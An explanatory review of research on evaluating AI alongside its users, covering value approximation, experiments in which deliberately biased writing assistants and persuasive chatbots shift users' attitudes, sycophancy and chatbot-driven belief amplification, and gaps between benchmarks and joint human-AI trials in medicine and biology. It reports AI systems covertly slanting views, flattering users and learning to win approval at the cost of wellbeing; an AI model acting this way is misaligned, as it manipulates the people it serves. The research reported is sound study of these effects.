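A machine may not need an exact account of anyone's values. In the office-supplies game, the robot should make 90 staples whenever θ is below 4/9, so that choice is right whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4. Much everyday work is similar. A calendar program can detect that its owner can't attend two meetings at once without any measure of how highly she values punctuality.

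People also act for one another with imperfect knowledge, as lawyers do for clients and employees for managers. LaCroix analyses alignment as a problem of this kind, and would have institutions ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" rather than whether it is perfectly aligned. This goal is more realistic, but clients can question and dismiss their lawyers. If people accept an approximate transfer of values because they can correct the machine, the assessment should include their ability to correct it.

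Approximating human values is easier to defend when the errors are small. A machine that assumed the patient at home was anti-rational would predict her behaviour perfectly but get her wishes exactly backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Even a modest error matters more when a machine repeats it. In the office-supplies game, the poor demonstration left the human with about 8% less than she could have had. An agent that relied on the same estimate for thousands of decisions would lose that much each time, whereas the varied errors of many human workers might cancel out.

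How much error is tolerable also depends on whose values the developer uses as the standard. Anthropic can compare a model's conduct with its written constitution without involving any users. To learn whether a health AI system acts on its patients' values, an evaluator has to compare its recommendations with choices those patients made after careful thought. If the two match closely for a narrow task, the evaluator could test later versions against the recorded choices and bring patients back only occasionally to check whether their values have changed.

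## Do machines change the values of the people who use them?

An evaluator who asks patients about their values a second time may find that the chatbot has changed those values. Several experiments have tested for this kind of influence, mostly by comparing people who have just used an AI system with people who have not.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay on a debated question. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and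 the assistant suggested that the penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants could press tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in more detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the content of the arguments cannot explain the whole shift. Even the users who accepted none of the assistant's words, about 30%, moved towards its view.

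Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

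This work follows a 2023 experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Of those whose AI assistant praised social media, 45% later said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. A critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. People who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true in 2026, the people who accepted no suggestions were probably more opposed to the assistant's view at the start, which makes their shift towards it more striking.

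In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began to evaluate the assistant's suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own idea, and then developed the suggested one. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. This explains how a suggestion can steer an essay even if writers reject its wording, but not why their opinions change afterwards. They may adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily.

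### How a small bias grows

A machine can also learn a bias from one group of people and pass it to another in a stronger form. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this in experiments with 1,401 people.

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "more sad". Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. For comparison, the researchers ran a similar experiment with a second group of people in place of the model.

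| Share of sets judged "more sad" | Chain with a model | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% | 53% |
| Model or second group, after seeing the first group's answers | 65% | 55% |
| New people, before they saw anyone else's answers | 50% | 51% |
| The same new people, while they saw those answers | 56% | 51% |

The last row covers answers people gave before seeing the model's or the other person's answer to the same set, so the new people had learned the model's bias and were applying it themselves. Their bias grew with practice, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

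The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". Nothing in the faces predicted those answers, so the model could do no better than always giving the more common one, and it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

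People's beliefs about where the answers came from also mattered. When the researchers told participants that the model's answers came from another person, the share of "more sad" judgements in the last block reached only 55%. Participants switched to the model's answer in 17% of disagreements, compared with 33% when they knew it came from an AI.

The same process can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, and by more in a longer follow-up. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

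In their main experiment, Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new participants' answers. They therefore showed each step of the loop, but not how much the bias would grow over repeated rounds.

### Persuasion and mutual reinforcement

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models that, unlike the writing assistant, argued openly. People in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, who moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to people who had chatted about a neutral topic. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. As a share of the scale, this is about as large as the shift in the first essay experiment, though the questions and participants differed.

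The AI's main advantage was the amount it wrote, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

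In those experiments, the AI had a fixed position to argue for. An ordinary chatbot also adapts to its user, so each may strengthen the other's beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a lonely user tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats the idea as plausible. He becomes more certain and says so, which makes the chatbot's next reply even more accepting.

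Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no person took part, the simulation is better evidence of how chatbots respond to paranoid messages than of how people respond to chatbots. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but such cases cannot show that the chatbot was the cause.

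### Judgements, attitudes and values

Glickman and Sharot measured judgements, such as how sad a set of faces looks. The writing and persuasion experiments measured attitudes, meaning support for or opposition to a particular thing, and the charity experiment measured one small act. None of these experiments measured values, which are more general standards of what is good or right that a person applies to many different questions.

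An attitude can change while the value behind it stays the same. Someone who cares above all about saving lives may stop opposing the death penalty because an assistant has changed her factual beliefs by convincing her that it deters murder. To detect a change in her values, researchers would have to check whether she answered differently on questions the assistant never raised, or whether she would now trade more of one good thing for another.

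Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so it is too early to conclude that people's values are safe. The long follow-up suggests that one conversation of about 14 minutes has little lasting effect, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day has a new conversation before the effect of the last one has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

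Because these experiments used deliberately biased models, they show what a slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted commercial assistants are. Bhat and colleagues chose an extreme case to make the process easier to see, and argue that supposedly neutral models also have political and moral biases. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three writing studies, called bias explicitly built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American. But Jakesch and colleagues had to keep inserting hidden instructions because their model tended to drop its assigned opinion when a writer argued strongly for the opposite one. If current assistants behave similarly, they may reinforce their users' opinions more often than they reverse them.

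The participants were also mostly paid online volunteers, who may put less thought into an essay than people writing for their own purposes. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant had more influence on the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it still clearly affected those who took four to six minutes. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot that argues with them, but they may also trust a chatbot they have relied on for months more than an unfamiliar one in a study.

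### Why approval afterwards is a poor measure

Even a modest change in what people want makes it harder to evaluate a system by asking them whether it served them well. For example, a hypothetical health chatbot causes five unnecessary hospital trips for each extra emergency it catches. Before using it, a patient would have accepted up to two. After a year of its cautious advice, she would accept up to six, so she approves of the chatbot even though it fails by her original standard. An evaluator cannot tell from her approval alone whether the chatbot served the values she already had or changed them.

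People sometimes prefer systems that are bad for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes 2026 work in which Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It also made them trust and prefer the AI more.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in real conversations where they appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the AI, but much less often where the AI appeared to have distorted their value judgements. Low ratings might therefore still be a useful warning when values are at stake. But the signs of distorted value judgement often included regret, so the study was more likely to find cases that users had come to dislike, and may have missed users who were content with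 their new values.

Dohnány and colleagues point out that developers also train models on ratings like these, so a model can learn to win approval even when that harms a user's long-term wellbeing. Value learning has a similar weakness, because the machine may learn preferences that it helped to create. However, a joint evaluation can also measure outcomes that don't depend on the patient's opinion, such as the number of missed emergencies, though her view of how many unnecessary trips are acceptable may change.

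### Three ways to correct for the change

An evaluator can judge a system by the values people held before they used it, but has to record those values beforehand because memory is unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before writing, and found that the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. They had not asked beforehand because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Leaving a longer gap between asking people and having them write, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

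A more basic weakness is that this method always gives the old values priority over the new ones. The patient may accept more trips because she has learned that late treatment is especially dangerous with her heart condition, in which case her earlier standard was less informed. And if Liscio and colleagues are right that people often discover their values only in a concrete situation, there may be little to record beforehand.

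Patients can become more cautious for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as ageing or a friend's illness, so a control group helps to show what caused a change. If researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot, they can estimate its effect by comparing the groups. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If an agreeable chatbot makes 50 cautious patients one point more cautious and 50 bold ones one point bolder, the average change is zero. Researchers would see both changes only if they had also recorded where each patient started. Over several years, it would also be hard to keep a control group away from AI, or from friends whose views AI had changed.

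Judgement after reflection takes account of what the patient has learned. The evaluator shows her her old and new answers, explains how the chatbot may have influenced her, and asks some time later which standard she endorses. But she has to judge her new values by those same values. In the essay experiment, telling people about the bias just after they had written did not reduce the shift. Waiting months might work better, since most of the effect of an AI conversation fades, but useful lessons fade as well. A patient who depends on the chatbot may also be unwilling to stop using it for that long.

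The three methods work better together. Earlier records show who changed, a control group shows how much of the change the chatbot caused, and reflection shows whether people accept the change. If a patient's old and new values still conflict after all three, the evaluator has to decide whether it was appropriate for the chatbot to change them.

### When influence is legitimate

Teachers, books and colleagues change people's values too. A nurse who has cared for dying patients may persuade a young doctor to think less about prolonging life and more about comfort, and few people would call this harm. An assessment that counted every change in values against a machine would penalize it for helping people learn in this way.

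One possible test is whether the influence rests on accurate information. The dots task had a correct answer, so it is easy to say that people learned something from the accurate algorithm and were misled by the biased one. Nobody has a list of correct values, but an evaluator can still check the facts a chatbot uses to change them. Users may not be able to do this themselves. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

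It also matters whether the influence works through reasons that a person can weigh. People who read the static list saw the assistant's arguments too, so the extra shift among people who wrote with the assistant must have come from how they encountered those arguments. They may just have given the arguments more attention, which would be fairly harmless. The influence is harder to defend if they adopted a view because they had found themselves typing it. Human influence doesn't work purely through reasons either, since the young doctor may imitate the nurse partly because he admires her.

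A further test is whether the influence is open. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded when they are told that a chatbot intends to persuade them. Nearly 96% of the chatbot's claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy, so even mostly accurate information can persuade partly because the listener doesn't know its purpose. In the essay experiment, however, the warning made no difference. That does not make the assistant's influence legitimate, because a warning protects people only if they can act on it, and they may have been unable to resist the influence or may have assumed that it affected only others.

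Human teachers disagree with one another, so a student who dislikes one teacher's view will probably hear a different one. But millions of people may use the same model, and a slant in it would push them all in the same direction.

By these standards, the assistant in the writing experiments fails. Most people did not notice its slant, and it changed their views more than reading its arguments did. A health chatbot would pass if it told a patient accurately how often symptoms like hers turn out to be serious, explained why it advised caution and left her free to disagree, even if she came to care more about avoiding risk. It is much harder to classify a chatbot that made no false claims and had no hidden aim, but whose cautious tone gradually made her more cautious. A cautious parent can have the same effect on a child, and people disagree about whether that is good.

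## Do tests of the machine alone predict what people achieve with it?

Researchers can give the same tasks to a model alone and to people who use it, then check whether the benchmark and the joint test produce similar results.

### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues found that health chatbots do far better alone than when ordinary people use them (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

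The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to deal with one or two of the scenarios as if they were at home. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

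People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. An increase of that size would take a group from being right a third of the time to being right about 47% of the time. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether people chose the right level of care. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

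| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ came last of the three at naming conditions alone and first in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap.

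The table also shows that, on average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. Participants then included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time, so the larger loss came after the model had mentioned something relevant.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other, who didn't mention this,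 to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss arose partly because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants lacked the knowledge to choose among them. Of the conditions participants finally gave, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some judged the suggestions by their tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

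The gap of 60 points between the models and their users probably overstates the problem. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had an advantage. The comparison on level of care is fairer because everyone had to choose a single level, and the gap there was about 13 points. For Llama 3, it was not statistically significant.

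The participants were also not ill. Someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully than a person working from a written case, or might be too frightened to describe them well. Either way, the trial does not support the idea that people will get the right answer from a model that can produce it when tested alone.

### Benchmarks and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether testing the models alone would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and found that each model's score was largely unrelated to how well its users had done. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users dealt with the matching scenario correctly. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since MedQA had very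 few questions on some conditions (only six on tinnitus).

Next they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

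The simulation hardly showed which scenarios people would find hard, which would have made it useful even though it was too optimistic. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 points more accurate on the level of care, real participants were only about two to three points more accurate. Where simulated patients were more accurate at naming conditions, real participants were no more accurate. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and the true relationship could be moderate or absent.

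*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had much more data. It took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and had online workers answer them with the help of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. When tested alone, the models' scores differed from the workers' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points if the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and by 10 points if they could answer freely. A developer who can't run a joint test can therefore roughly halve the error by letting the model answer freely, as it does when people use it.

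Even the free-text score poorly predicted what people achieved on individual questions. The correlation was about 0.45, so the score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between questions. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if people with the model had performed just as the model did alone. Adding people's own unaided scores to the prediction raised the correlation from about 0.45 to between 0.55 and 0.63.

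The conversations help to explain why. Only 34% of them worked like a benchmark, where the user copied the question almost word for word and submitted the model's answer. Many people asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number in a maths problem. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, so most of these errors did not come from users ignoring a correct answer.

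People sometimes improved on the model too. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than the model alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%. With the weaker Llama, they were more accurate on 44% and less accurate on 39%. As a result, the standalone test ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them. GPT-4o led by 25 points alone, but by only five or nine points when people used the models, depending on whether they had tried the question themselves first. A company that relied on the 25-point gap to choose between an expensive model and a cheap one could easily make the wrong decision.

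Chang and colleagues then tried to build a better simulated user by training GPT-4o on the real conversations. The next table compares how well four methods predicted joint accuracy on questions that were not in the simulator's training data.

| Predictor | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 points | 40 points |
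| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

As in the medical trial, the untrained simulator made too few of the mistakes real users make. Its correlations were also lower than those of the free-text test, which needs no simulated user. Training helped a lot, but it required thousands of real conversations, so an evaluator has to run a joint test before the simulator can replace one. The researchers tested the simulator on new questions from the same benchmark with the same two models, so it is unknown whether it would work for a new model or a different kind of task.

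### The average across 106 experiments

A single trial can be unrepresentative. In a 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that scored the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and none used a current model. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options.

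The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

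The human–AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation but not synergy. The second comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because the researchers could identify the better of the two only after seeing the scores, and luck helps determine which one comes out ahead when their scores are close.

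| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than machine | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Machine better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative work is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative work and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks divide more naturally between person and machine. A person can supply the idea for an illustration and leave the routine detail to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

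The last two rows matter most for prediction. Someone who knows both the machine's score and the person's can make a reasonable guess about whether the pair will beat the machine, but the machine's score alone is not enough. If the person is better, the pair will probably do better than either alone. If the machine is better, the person will probably improve with its help but still do worse than the machine alone. These guesses are about the average, and results differed between experiments. Nearly all of that variation was real rather than due to chance, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only part of it. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall.

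### Whether the participants had a chance to learn

The average loss may partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first published December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people completed about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the machine was reliable. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

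The average g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence looks stronger in studies where people also saw explanations of the machine's answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, unless people have seen similar explanations turn out to be wrong.

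The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. In three studies where they could follow people from case to case, people with useful signals learned to agree more with a machine that was better than they were. That would bring their score closer to the machine's, but to beat it they would also have to learn when it is wrong.

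If Berger and colleagues are right, a short joint test may underestimate what experienced users achieve. A radiologist who has used the same system for a year and followed up on her patients knows things about its errors that a volunteer cannot learn in half an hour. But many tasks give users no such feedback. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home and recovers may never learn whether the advice was good or she was lucky.

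### Novices in a biology laboratory

Benchmarks can overestimate danger for the same reasons that they overestimate benefit. Language models now outscore experts on several tests of biological knowledge, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials but together stood in for the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added towards the end.

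Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference to this main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

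Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed with the internet and 40% with the models. Far fewer succeeded, so by their estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence that the models are harmless.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without them. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It suggests that access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect.

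High benchmark scores did not lead to high success rates. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows people what to do with their hands. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

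*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when all the work took place on a computer. Novices used models of a similar age, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with the models. Four of the benchmarks also had scores for experts working without AI, and the assisted novices beat those scores on three of them.

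Yet the best models alone usually beat the novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which the novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. That result may be less reliable, because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped using the test early.

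The two biology studies differ in more than the setting, and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that a test meant to predict what people can do in a laboratory must have them attempt something close to the real task, and that adding people to a benchmark is not enough. For assessing the risk of misuse, the model's standalone score may even be the more cautious guide to written work, because a test with inexperienced users would underestimate a novice who learned to copy the model's answers.

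### Where measures of the machine did predict joint results

Some facts about a machine do predict what people achieve with it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, with one of 13 models or with none. The amount of computing used to train each model, which an evaluator can estimate without testing any users, predicted the translators' results. Each tenfold increase went with a 12.3% gain in speed and a 0.18 standard deviation improvement in quality. A later experiment, published under the same main title in 2025, covered more than 500 managers, data analysts and consultants. In that experiment, a tenfold increase reduced the time taken by 6.3%.

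These studies are good evidence that better models help professionals more, at least in work that people can do largely through text. They are less useful for choosing between two particular models, because the models a buyer is comparing often differ by much less than a factor of ten in training compute, and because the effect varied with the user and the task. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones, so an agency with expert staff could not have relied on the average. The studies also compared models by training compute, and benchmark scores might track these gains more closely or less closely than compute does.

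Another successful predictor comes from comparing the machine's answers with the person's, case by case. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much the machine's predictions would add for someone who already had the human judgements and used both perfectly. A machine adds little if it is right only where people already are, as in Radpour's laboratory example. Across four tasks in an existing set of experiments, this measure predicted how much people improved with the machine's advice.

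Four tasks are too few to rule out coincidence, and the result concerns only improvement over people alone, not synergy. But the method requires only that people and the machine answer the same cases separately, without a joint test. If the result holds up, an evaluator could use the method to decide which systems are worth an expensive trial.

The successes and failures suggest that standalone measures generally do best at ranking models of very different ability and at predicting averages over many users. They are much worse at predicting how well people will perform, or which cases they will do well on, particularly when users have to supply the information or judge an answer in a field they don't know.

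### Trials published in 2026 with newer models

Newer models might make these problems less serious, for instance by asking for missing details. Two trials from 2026 give some indication of whether they do, although both used models released in 2025.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used Llama 4 Scout to build a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one did worse with help.

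This result is much better than that of the medical trial with the public, but the two are hard to compare. The physicians had expert knowledge, and the assistant received the complete question, so no information could get lost on the way. These two conditions may explain the difference more than the model does.

By the paper's counts, the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians did better with the assistant than without it, but not as well as the assistant alone.

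A standalone test would also have missed the apparent effect of the assistant's citations. When the assistant was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician usually kept the right answer if no citation seemed to support the assistant. When a citation did seem to support it, physicians kept only eight of 23 right answers. The researchers did not test the assistant without citations, so they cannot show that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. Physicians who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

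*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and lie detection. The model was about 19 points more accurate than the people. The best way of combining them used confidence to choose between the human and machine answers. It was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points better than the model alone, but this difference is far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they improved on the questions it got right but not on those it got wrong.

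### When joint evidence favours removing the person

Results like these can also support taking people out of the decision, which supporters of joint tests may not welcome. If a machine scores 87.5% and doctors who use it score 82.6%, a hospital that cares only about accuracy should let the machine decide. Only a joint test can reveal this, because testing the machine and the doctors separately does not show how much accuracy the doctors would lose by overruling good advice.

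In some settings, though, the person cannot be removed. A patient at home has to describe her symptoms to the chatbot herself, and she decides whether to call an ambulance. The practical remedy is to change what she has to do in the conversation. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and that a chatbot for the public will need similar skills.

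Where the person can be removed, average accuracy may be the wrong measure for deciding whether to do so. A reviewer of an earlier version of the meta-analysis argued, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise accurate machines mainly to guard against rare but serious errors. Software that is wrong 0.1% of the time can still bring down a system. The reviewer therefore expected human supervision to continue even when the pair no longer does better on average than the machine alone.

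For this argument to hold in the dermatology trial, the errors physicians prevented by overruling the assistant would have to be, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they added. If they had simply copied it, they would have corrected 67 wrong decisions but got 31 wrong in which they had correctly overruled it. Nobody measured how harmful the errors were, since these were exam questions. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases might not have come up at all in 736 decisions, so a trial of this size provides almost no evidence about whether physicians would catch it.

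Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that people should be removed. They point out that in more than 95% of the systems they studied, the machine gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is only one way to divide the work. Only three experiments gave each side its own part of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval was too wide to show a real gain. Before a hospital takes its doctors out of a decision, it would be sensible to test such a division with doctors who have had time to learn where the machine fails.

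## Does the person still make a difference?

A hospital that has doctors review an AI's answers needs to know whether they change those answers, and whether the changes are improvements. A joint score for the doctor and the AI isn't enough to show this. A doctor who approves every answer gets the same score as the AI alone, and so does a doctor who corrects 20 errors and introduces 20 new ones. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to count separately the wrong answers each doctor corrects and the right answers she makes wrong.

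### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose a reviewer sees every answer a machine gives. She corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overturns 3% of its right answers. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, her check changes accuracy by

0.40 × (1 − a) − 0.03 × a.

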